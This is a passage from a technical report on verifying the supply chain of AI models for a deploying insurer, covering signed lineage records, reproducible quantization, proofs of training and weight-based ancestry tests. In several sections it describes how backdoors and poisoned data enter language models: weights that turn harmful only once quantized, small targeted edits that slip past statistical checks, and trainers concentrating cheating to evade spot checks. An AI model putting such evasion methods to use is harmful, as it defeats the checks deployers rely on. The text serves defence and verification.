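Neither Maruseac and colleagues nor CoSAI names a post-quantum signature that OMS supports. A deployer that needs one should ask which algorithm the supplier uses and test whether its own verification software accepts it. Signature size shouldn't be an obstacle. NIST's post-quantum signatures range from about 2.4 to 50 kilobytes, compared with about 70 bytes for ECDSA, but even the largest is tiny beside a 16 GB model.

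The choice of algorithm is less simple. NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Shortly before the joint statement, Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the method offers no practical attack, but that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the standard's long-term security. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the undisclosed weaknesses described in their joint statement are unrelated to these results, so their assurance about the post-quantum standards covers those weaknesses but doesn't remove the doubts about lattices.

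*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. ML-DSA also uses lattices but SLH-DSA does not, so a supplier could sign important releases with both and let deployers require both signatures.

The US signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), advises operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum algorithms. Otto reports that new purchases for those systems must use such algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that federal agencies must finish the move by 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

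These deadlines don't bind the insurer, but it can ask its suppliers to re-sign, with a post-quantum method, any older releases that it still uses or must keep as evidence. Suppliers should do this while they can still trust the old signatures. If the old signing method is later broken, they would need other proof that their archived files are the ones they originally released.

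## Tracing a model through fine-tuning, merging and quantization

The insurer's model passed from its developer to a fine-tuner and then to a quantizer. The insurer can check the developer's signature on the original 16-bit weights and the quantizer's signature on the 4-bit file. Both checks can pass even if the quantizer started from a different model, because neither signature covers the fine-tuning or the quantization.

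The insurer therefore needs a signed record of each step and some way to find out whether the record is true.

### What a lineage record has to contain

A record of one step should identify:

- the parent, by the hash of every model that went into the step
- the data used for training or calibration, also by hash
- the recipe, meaning all the settings, including random seeds
- the tools, by exact version
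- the environment, such as the compiler and the type of processor
- the output, by hash

The hashes link each step's record to the next. If the fine-tuner's record gives its output hash as 7f3a… and the quantizer's record gives the same value for its parent, both records concern the same file. If a record has no output hash, anyone can attach it to a different model, as they could a certificate of conformance. A record that identifies the parent only by name could refer to any version the developer has published under that name.

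The information deployers get today about a model's lineage is mostly names. People who upload a fine-tune to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its base model. Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to find 419 models fine-tuned from models that a security database lists as unsafe. The true number is probably higher, because such a count misses fine-tunes without the tag.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging each pair of corresponding numbers. This complicates the record because the merged model has several parents, perhaps from different companies. Since averaging is simple arithmetic, a deployer with both parents and the mixing proportions should be able to repeat it exactly. With three or more parents, the deployer also needs to know the order in which the weights were added, because it can change the last digits of the result.

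Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an automated gate that checks a model's signed records before anyone in an organisation can use it. The gate admits the model, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review if evidence is missing. They have not yet reported results from running one. Most public models still come without such records, so a strict gate would hold back nearly all of them.

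### What the existing formats record

In *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021) built a signed bill of materials for models, with a tool that warns users if someone later discredits a dataset that went into the model. A list of components is useful for tracing such problems even when nobody can prove it complete. L-3 took almost a year to ask which other parts Hong Dark had supplied, but a deployer with a bill of materials can immediately look up which other components of a model came from the same supplier.

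Several competing formats can now record this information. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) and in-toto come from ordinary software, where developers use them to describe how source code became a program. CycloneDX and SPDX are bill-of-materials formats that now cover models and datasets. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format made for models. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards and has not adopted the draft.

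| Format | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA | How a build system produced a file, with general fields for inputs and settings | Any requirement to list the calibration data or compiler settings of a quantized model |
| in-toto | Signed statements that link the inputs of a step to its outputs | A fixed list of what a statement about a model must contain |
| CycloneDX | The models, datasets and other components in a product | Any requirement to tie calibration data to the quantized file, or to describe the build environment |
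| SPDX | Much the same inventory, including training processes | Proof that the inventory is true |
| IETF draft | Hashes of training documents, weights, quantized file and quantization program | A parent model for a fine-tune, the calibration data, and enough detail to recreate the environment |

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent the lineage of AI models, which includes several parent models, crosses company boundaries and involves steps that don't produce exactly the same result when repeated. This claim seems too strong for the formats, since a list of inputs can presumably hold two parent models as easily as one. The larger problem is that suppliers can leave the relevant fields empty and still comply.

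Sharif's draft goes furthest, linking five signed records that run from training data to the model's individual answers. Each record contains the hash of the one before. The trainer hashes every document on a list of training data and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, so it can later prove that a given document was on the list. But this does not prove that the model was trained on the listed documents, or only on them. The sample record also has a field for the number of documents that a poisoning screen flagged, and a deployer would have to take that number on trust. The March 2026 version uses elliptic-curve signatures, which Sharif plans to supplement with a post-quantum method.

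### The 198-repository study

If a step can be repeated exactly, the deployer doesn't have to trust the record of it. The deployer can rerun the step on the declared inputs and compare the result with the released file bit for bit, which is called re-derivation. Software projects already do this on a large scale. In continuous tests of Debian, a version of Linux, more than 96 percent of packages come out identical when built twice under deliberately different conditions.

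Quantization looks like a good candidate for an outsider to repeat, because it involves no training. Liu and Tsai (2026) measured how often outsiders have enough information to do so in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Two had no usable weights file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers.

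Liu and Tsai checked whether an outsider could obtain each repository's full-precision weights and any calibration file, and whether the publisher had recorded the quantization program's version and build environment. None of the 198 repositories met all these conditions, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so they also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, and one gave some of the build settings, but none named the compiler or the type of processor.

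The input files were easier to get. The weights and any calibration file were publicly available for 148 repositories (75 percent), counting weights from the declared base model's repository. For a fine-tune, those may be the parent's weights instead of the ones the quantizer used. The count falls to 111 if each repository must supply its own full-precision file.

#### How two honest quantizers get different files

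llama.cpp stores weights in small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight in it has a short integer code. In simplified form, the stored weight is the code times the scale. With a scale of 0.02, code 5 stands for 0.10 and code 6 for 0.12, so a weight of 0.107 becomes 0.10. The program tries different scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. If the publisher supplies a calibration file, made by running the model on sample text, errors in the more important weights count for more.

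The search for a scale involves many calculations of the form *a* × *b* + *c*. Some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others use a fused operation that rounds only once, at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. Rounding it to 1.51 before subtracting gives 0, while the fused operation gives 0.0029. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference this small can change which one the program keeps, and therefore which codes it stores.

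Whether the program fuses these operations depends on the compiler and the processor. Liu and Tsai quantized the same model with default builds of llama.cpp for x86 and arm64 processors, and the outputs differed in three of the four formats. When they turned off fusing with a single compiler setting, all four matched.

The setting had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a difference within measurement error. A proposal to make the setting the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

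#### Eight files from four repositories

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight published files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version from each of four repositories in their sample. They compared only the weights, because llama.cpp can write local file paths into the header. They reproduced one of the eight using the information on the model cards.

They were missing two details: whether the program had fused multiplication and addition, and the exact recipe. The cards named a standard 4-bit setting, but in three of the models the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision. The named setting doesn't reproduce these choices, but anyone can read them from the header of the published file.

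With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 and five on arm64.

| Model | 4-bit file, x86 | 4-bit file, arm64 | 8-bit file, x86 | 8-bit file, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Match | Match | Match | 1 of 335 parts differs |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Match | Match | Match | 1 of 335 parts differs |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No match | No match | Match | Match |

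The two near misses on arm64 are harmless. Some blocks contain only zeros, and the two processor types store them as different codes that represent the same values. A hash comparison still fails because the codes differ.

Liu and Tsai tried six configurations to reproduce the 4-bit file of Qwen2.5-7B, but the best reproduced only 170 of its 339 parts. The file's publisher had used an older llama.cpp release, which adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai never found the publisher's set-up, so they couldn't tell whether the file had been altered.

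The publisher offers 23 quantized versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Liu and Tsai reproduced none of them from the model card alone, but reproduced all 23 once they had the quantization recipe. The same was true of the 4-bit version of an IBM Granite model.

However, they could not recreate the calibration file. When they ran the right model on the right text with the stated release, none of the file's 186 entries came out identical. The typical difference was about 0.005 percent, but quantizing with their version of the file changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. The publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself and include its hash in the record.

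All these repositories came from a single publisher that discloses more than most, so the success rate is weak evidence about other publishers. The study also covered only quantization on CPUs. Other popular methods run on GPUs and may not give identical results each time.

### Why a signature on the quantized file is not enough

A valid signature from whoever quantized the model doesn't rule out a backdoor in the 4-bit file, because a dishonest signer could have planted one before signing. Someone has to repeat the quantization before the deployer can verify that the file came from the original weights.

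Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a manifest of everything it used, including the source weights, recipe, calibration file and build environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish signed results in a transparency log. The insurer could then rely on a published match, as long as at least one rebuilder was honest. This would also suit a fine-tuner that is willing to share its full-precision weights with a rebuilder under a confidentiality agreement, but not with every customer.

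The scheme depends on honest runs producing the same result. If they don't, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, randomly placed changes to a model with 1.5 billion weights could pass as ordinary variation between machines.

A targeted attacker needs far fewer changes. In one demonstration, a small edit made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All three of Liu and Tsai's statistical checks missed the edit, though an exact comparison would catch it. Sharif's draft relies on a similar statistical check, in which verifiers reject a quantized model if the error in any layer is too large.

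#### Checking a sample of blocks

Instead of repeating the whole quantization, a verifier could rebuild a random sample of blocks. Say the insurer's model has eight billion weights in groups of 256, which makes 31.25 million blocks. If someone has altered *m* of the *N* blocks and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

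where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* blocks from *n*. When the sample is a small part of the model, this is close to 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ, the formula for sampling chips from a large lot.

| Altered blocks | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 312,500 (1%) | 299 |
| 10,000 | about 9,400 |
| 100 | about 920,000 |
| 1 | about 29.7 million |

Checking 299 randomly chosen blocks gives a verifier a 95 percent chance of detecting tampering if 1 percent of the blocks were altered, but if only one block was altered, the verifier must check 95 percent of the model to have the same chance. An attacker who knows which weights to change has no reason to alter as many as 1 percent of them.

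Sampling also saves less work than it seems to, because the verifier still has to download the whole source file. An ordinary hash covers the entire file, so the verifier needs all of it to confirm that the source weights behind each sampled block are genuine. A verifier that can repeat the quantization exactly should therefore do so for the whole model.

### Faithful copies of malicious weights

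A perfect match shows that the weights were quantized as declared. If the source weights contain a backdoor, a faithful quantization will normally contain it too, and anyone who honestly repeats the quantization will still confirm the match.

Researchers have shown that an attacker can even prepare full-precision source weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them, and then behave harmfully. Whoever quantizes them has done nothing wrong, and the record of that step is accurate. Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7 percent from published research on such attacks. Liu and Tsai ran the code from one of these studies on a small model and did not get a working attack, so the method may be less dependable than that figure suggests.

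Someone may also have chosen the calibration file to cause harm, and a manifest only identifies which file the quantizer used. Re-derivation shows that the quantizer didn't secretly alter its output, but the insurer still has to test the 4-bit file's behaviour and decide whether to trust whoever made the source.

### Replaying parts of a training run

The insurer also wants to know whether the fine-tuner trained only on the declared claims data. Re-derivation doesn't normally work here, because training runs that follow the same procedure on different hardware produce different weights. A trainer can make training exactly repeatable, for example by logging how the machine rounded its results, but this slows training and requires special software.

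Proof-of-learning, which researchers introduced in 2021, accepts some drift. The trainer saves copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and records which data it used at each step. A verifier picks a stretch of the run, starts from the checkpoint at its beginning and trains with the recorded data. It accepts if

‖*W*ᵥ − *W*ₜ‖ ≤ δ

where *W*ᵥ stands for the verifier's weights, *W*ₜ for the trainer's next checkpoint, and δ for the largest drift that the verifier will put down to hardware.

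The weakness lies in δ. If it is too small, honest trainers fail, but if it is large enough for all of them to pass, a dishonest trainer can make changes within the margin. Longer stretches of training need a larger margin. *SciCheck* (2026) cites two papers, from 2022 and 2023, that describe attacks on the method. Nicolas Papernot, who had helped devise proof-of-learning, co-wrote the later one, *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*.

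Proof-of-training-data, from 2023, relies on a language model briefly memorizing its most recent training examples unusually well. A verifier can test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data that the trainer says came just before it. This works reasonably well for showing that the trainer used the declared data. But that data will still leave the expected traces if the trainer adds poisoned examples to it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the method could not reliably detect added data.

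#### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*PoTS* (2025) moves the check into the training run, where an auditor repeats single steps as the trainer completes them. The auditor bases its tolerance for mismatches on how much its own honest runs vary. Checking one step at a time limits how much drift can build up and lets the auditor stop a poisoned run early.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient is the direction and size of the change computed in a training step. Later operations, such as limits on the size of a step, can hide a manipulation in the weights even though it is still visible in the gradient. The researchers measured how much gradients differ between honest runs on ten kinds of graphics processor and rejected any that fell outside that range.

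Their method caught every attack they tried, including skipped data, lower-precision training and an attack designed around the method's limits. The last attack got past proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each. With fixed training settings, the method wrongly rejected less than 0.5 percent of honest work. The method added 14.3 percent to the computation.

The method needs a committee with an honest majority to do the replaying, and the trainer must put down a deposit that it loses if caught cheating. The committee may also need to see the training data, which an insurer with confidential claims data might not allow. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer's stored state, the running averages that many training programs use to adjust each step.

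In Liu and Sharma's system, which needs no committee, a program on the trainer's machine adds fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data to a signed chain at every training step. It also repeats a random 1 percent of the steps to check whether the recorded data produce the recorded change. An outsider can then check the chain without a graphics processor. With the system, training models of up to two billion weights took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory.

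In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system detected nearly all data changes large enough to poison a model, but they spread those changes evenly over the run. The spot-check arithmetic applies here too. If a trainer cheats in 299 steps, repeating 1 percent of the steps has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 1 percent if the trainer cheats in a single step. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model, but that alone doesn't show whether they would still work if the trainer put them all into one or two steps.

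The recording program also runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program to make tampering difficult and assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. They call this an engineering assumption, and a determined trainer would have good reason to attack the program.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In a proof of training, the trainer first publishes commitments to its data and weights, which fix both without revealing them. It then proves that a stated training procedure, applied to the committed data, produces the committed weights. The verifier learns neither the data nor the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier does learn the procedure, which many companies treat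 as a trade secret.

Here the proof covers the arithmetic itself, so the verifier doesn't have to tolerate drift. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for deep learning. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a trainer can now combine the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for the whole run.

The difficulty is cost. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected figures for four earlier systems.

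| System | Model | Weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per training step |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per training step |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days for a model about 800 times smaller than the insurer's. But the systems differ widely in speed. Liu and Sharma cite under a second per step for zkDL on a network about the same size as Kaizen's.

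Proving how an adapter was trained takes less computing because the large base model stays fixed and the proof covers changes to only a few weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step for an adapter with an inner dimension of 8 and 31 seconds for one with 16, the size of the insurer's adapter. For 10,000 steps, that is roughly two to four days of computing. A laptop can then check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds. A fine-tuner could spend that long on an important release, although a larger base model would presumably take longer.

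A dishonest trainer can commit to poisoned data, train on them as declared and still produce a valid proof. Someone would have to inspect the data to detect this, but the proof keeps them secret. Some of these systems, including the one by Liang and colleagues, also depend on elliptic curves, so the current uncertainty about elliptic-curve signatures applies to them too.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving the finished model's test performance instead of its training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model scores on them. Liang and colleagues estimate that this proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, based on adding up measurements of the separate parts of the calculation. The proof could support a claim about performance, but it gives no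 evidence of which base model or data the fine-tuner used.

### Training in secure hardware

The fine-tuner could instead train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip. The chip signs a statement identifying the training program and data it loaded and the weights it produced. Nobody has to repeat the run or prove every calculation, and Su and colleagues see this efficiency as the method's main appeal. The method could also cover quantization whose results vary between runs.

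The insurer then has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's isolation from the rest of the machine. Su and colleagues cite recent attacks on AI workloads in such environments that exploit the processor's internal behaviour or the host machine. Even if the chip is sound, its statement shows only that a particular program ran on particular inputs. Someone still has to inspect the program, and poisoned data can pass through secure hardware, as it can through a zero-knowledge proof.

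Checkpoints, step-by-step fingerprints and hardware statements all have to come from the training run. The insurer can require them in the contract for its next fine-tune, but a fine-tuner that kept no records of the model it has already delivered cannot create this evidence afterwards.

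## Identifying a model's ancestry when records are missing

Fine-tuned weights retain traces of the model they started from. Even if the fine-tuner kept no training records, the insurer can use these traces to check whether its fine-tune descends from the base model that the fine-tuner named. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that Hugging Face does not verify claims about a model's parent, and cites a finding that more than 60 percent of the models there document no parent.

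### Testing two sets of weights for independence

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents a statistical test for two models with the same architecture. The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that the models started training from separately drawn random weights. Such models count as independent even if they learned from the same data, or if one learned to imitate the other's answers.

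The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units being arbitrary. Hidden units are intermediate values. Each layer of a typical language model contains a block that computes thousands of them and adds up their contributions. Each unit has its own row of incoming weights, and swapping two units together with all their weights leaves the model's answers unchanged, apart from rounding. The random starting weights don't favour any order, and ordinary training treats all units alike, so unit 500 in one model should resemble unit 500 in an independent model no more than it resembles any other unit there. Fine-tuning, however, changes each row slightly and leaves it in its place.

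The test works as follows:

1. For one layer, compare every unit's row in the first model with every unit's row in the second.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). Here *n* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between the two units in a pair.
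4. Convert *r* into a p-value.
5. Repeat this for every layer and combine the p-values.

Suppose a layer has only five units, and the best pairing swaps units 1 and 2 but matches the other three with their counterparts. Then Σ*d*² is 2 and *r* is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible pairings, five give an *r* of 0.9 or more, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 4 percent. This is the chance of seeing an order at least this well preserved if the models are independent. The chance that they are independent is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely a relationship was before the test.

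Real layers have far more units (14,336 in Llama 3.1-8B), so p-values can become extremely small. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models in all 210 pairs, 69 of them related. For every related pair, the p-value was too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. For Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, it was 0.60. The test detected relationships even after heavy fine-tuning. It linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from it through training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

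This wide gap lets the insurer set a strict threshold. If it compared its model with 40 unrelated base models and accepted any p-value below 5 percent, it should expect about two false matches. A threshold of one in a billion should reduce that to practically none, and would still have identified all 69 related pairs.

#### Shuffled units

A dishonest fine-tuner can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. In many current models, each hidden unit multiplies two values, each computed from a row in a different set of weights. Anyone who shuffles the rows of one set must shuffle the other the same way, or the model stops working properly. The second test pairs the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree.

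This version has no mathematical guarantee on its error rate. But its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values should be. Results for related pairs stayed close to zero, even when the researchers replaced the block in one layer and retrained it from scratch. The second test also works on models of different sizes. It identified which layers Meta had kept when it pruned Llama 3.1-8B, removing parts of the model to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

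### How far common changes move a model

Other methods measure how similar two models are instead of testing for independence. HuRef, from 2024, compares the directions of certain combinations of attention weights, which barely change during fine-tuning. REEF, from 2025, runs both models on the same inputs and compares their internal activity. AWM matches up the models' layers before comparing their attention weights. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) introduces a newer method and compares it with all three on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models.

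| Method | AUC | Related pairs found at a 1% false-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% |
| Spanner | 0.991 | 97% |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 87% |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30% |

With 90 unrelated pairs, a 1 percent limit on false alarms allows none. AWM's developers assembled the pairs, which may favour their method, and AWM can only compare models with the same tokenizer. Spanner can also compare models with different tokenizers. It expresses the difference between two models as an angle, from 0 radians for equivalent models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. Ritch measured how far common changes move a small model.

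| Change | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for 100 steps | 0.02 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 0.02 |
| Equal merge of two related models | about 0.14 from each parent |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 0.26 |
| Removal of 4 of 28 layers | 0.39 |
| Quantization to 3 bits | 0.53 |

Spanner missed two of the 60 related pairs. One miss seems to be an error in the benchmark, because the supposed descendant's model card names a different base model. The other was Llama 3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1-8B and then trained at length on the outputs of larger models (distillation). Its distance from its parent was 1.565, so it looked unrelated, although Zhu and colleagues' layer-by-layer test found the connection. The insurer should therefore try a second method before accusing a fine-tuner of naming the wrong base.

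If a developer trains a new model from random weights purely by distillation, the new model inherits no weights from its teacher, so comparing weights cannot identify the teacher. Weight comparisons also don't show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

#### Taking a merge apart

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a model with a library of 37 base models after reading only 100 to 300 megabytes of its weights. It can handle quantized files like the insurer's. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity with its full-precision parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

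The tool can also estimate the proportions in a merge. If a weight is 0.10 in one parent, 0.20 in the other and 0.13 in the merged model, the first parent contributed 70 percent. In general, the tool looks for the proportions α that best fit

*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

where *y* is a sample of the merged model's weights and each *x* is the same sample from a possible parent. It used about 500,000 weights and came within 0.011 of the published proportions for one merge, although the merging method had randomly dropped some of the parents' changes. Fine-tuning after the merge makes the result much less clear.

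For ordinary ancestry, the researchers tested 15 models against eight possible bases. The tool identified all 13 true parents and raised no false alarms on the other 107 pairs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Because a false accusation can do serious damage, the tool names a parent only if the estimated probability is at least 90 percent.

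### Comparison with reading a chip's die

An ancestry test cannot distinguish a fine-tune with a backdoor from a clean one, because both descend from the same base model. Opening a chip to read its die has a similar limit. The die in L-3's faulty display memory carried Samsung's logo, and the chips probably were Samsung's, but the logo did not show that someone had already used them.

In Ritch's measurements, 100 steps of fine-tuning moved a model about as far as 8-bit quantization did, so a small distance between two models could result from either a routine conversion or a short period of undeclared training.

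An ancestry test needs the weights of the suspected parent, so if the fine-tuner secretly started from an unpublished model, the insurer can show that the declared base is wrong but can't identify the real one.

### When only the answers are available

If the insurer can only send prompts to a model, it has to compare the model's answers with those of the suspected ancestor. Similar answers alone are weak evidence of ancestry. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of the original Llama, which was trained independently, than to those of CodeLlama, which was fine-tuned from Llama 2.

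Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect model derives from a possible parent by using control models known not to be the suspect's ancestors. They send the same short random prompts to all the models and count how often the next token from the possible parent, and from each control, matches the suspect's. They report a relationship only if the possible parent matches significantly more often than every control.

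They tested this method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the largest with 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the parents the method reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true relationships (its recall). Precision was close to 100 percent when the tester started with one suspected parent instead of a list, as the insurer would.

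Using more prompts reveals more relationships but also causes more false alarms. On the larger of two benchmarks, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56 to 77 percent and lowered precision from 95 to 92 percent. For example, suppose a suspect matches a possible parent on 42 percent of prompts and the closest control on 40 percent. Chance would produce a gap this large about 6 percent of the time with 3,000 prompts, but only 0.2 percent of the time with 10,000. With 10,000 prompts, the test would therefore report a relationship, even though the two models might only have learned from similar data.

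The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 percent on one benchmark and below 10 percent on the other, which included specialised medical and coding models. Two medical models may often agree because both specialise in medicine, so the tester needs other medical models as controls.

Distillation can also make output tests misleading, since a model trained to imitate another often gives the same answers. Ritch suggests combining output tests with weight tests. If the outputs are close but the weights look independent, imitation is a likely explanation.

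Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. So does *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that needs the possible parent's token probabilities but only text from the suspect. A provider that recognises the test prompts could alter its answers to them. (Checking which model a hosted service is running raises further problems, which the next section covers.)

#### Traces of the training order

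A developer can get stronger evidence from the order of its own training data, because models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability a suspect model assigns to passages from the developer's training data, and checks whether it is higher for passages that came later in the developer's training run. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an independent model can show this pattern only by chance, whatever data it was trained on, so the test gives an exact p-value.

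The researchers tested 41 fine-tunes of the open Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six of them. In three of those six, the fine-tuning that hid the ancestry had also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, and detecting them takes about 100,000 tokens of text for the Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo.

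The method also exposed an apparent error in a developer's records. According to its documentation, one Pythia model was trained on data without duplicates, but its memorization of passages follows the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The insurer can't run this test without the developer's help, because few developers publish their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

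### Fingerprints that a developer plants

The traces described so far arise from ordinary training, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) calls them passive fingerprints. A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release. In one method that Zhu and colleagues describe, the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string, which technically creates a backdoor with a harmless effect. The developer can later give a suspect model the beginning of the string and check whether the model completes it.

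An investigator can check for a planted fingerprint with an ordinary prompt, without the suspect model's weights. But the developer has to alter the model before anyone copies it, and later changes may weaken the fingerprint. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests its fingerprints against fine-tuning, pruning and merges in which the marked model contributes as little as 10 percent. Zhu and colleagues cite a related problem with watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's text. A model can learn to produce them, but further fine-tuning tends to weaken this ability.

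Keeping the string secret is a drawback for a deployer. The insurer has to either let the developer run the check or obtain the string, and anyone who knows the string could train an unrelated model to complete it.

### Disputes over relabelled models

#### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In 2024 a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that can interpret images. Users soon accused the team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), Llama3-V's code was very similar to MiniCPM's, with some variables renamed, and its tokenizer included special symbols that MiniCPM's developers had newly defined.

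Llama3-V and MiniCPM shared code, but that doesn't prove they shared weights. Better evidence was that both models could read ancient characters on a collection of bamboo slips. MiniCPM's developers had spent months scanning and labelling the slips and had not published the data. Llama3-V even made the same mistakes as MiniCPM, so the skill helped identify its ancestry, although the developers hadn't intended it as a fingerprint.

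The two students admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's and apologised, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. The team also removed Llama3-V from public view.

#### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of values. Bin Adil and Aamir report that HonestAGI's correlations for unrelated pairs of models ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. HonestAGI also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost.

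Huawei replied the next day that it had developed the model independently and had not built it by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun it.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The copyright notice shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, which is open source, but not that it used Alibaba's weights. A correlation of 0.927 is well above the range for unrelated pairs, but the accuser supplied that range, and the method reduces millions of weights in each layer to a few numbers.

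#### Solar and GLM

A similarity score can mislead without a baseline, as a third dispute shows. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that its competitor Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko cited a 96.8 percent similarity between some of the models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the values passing through each layer. The accusation was serious because Upstage was competing in a government project that required companies to train their models from scratch.

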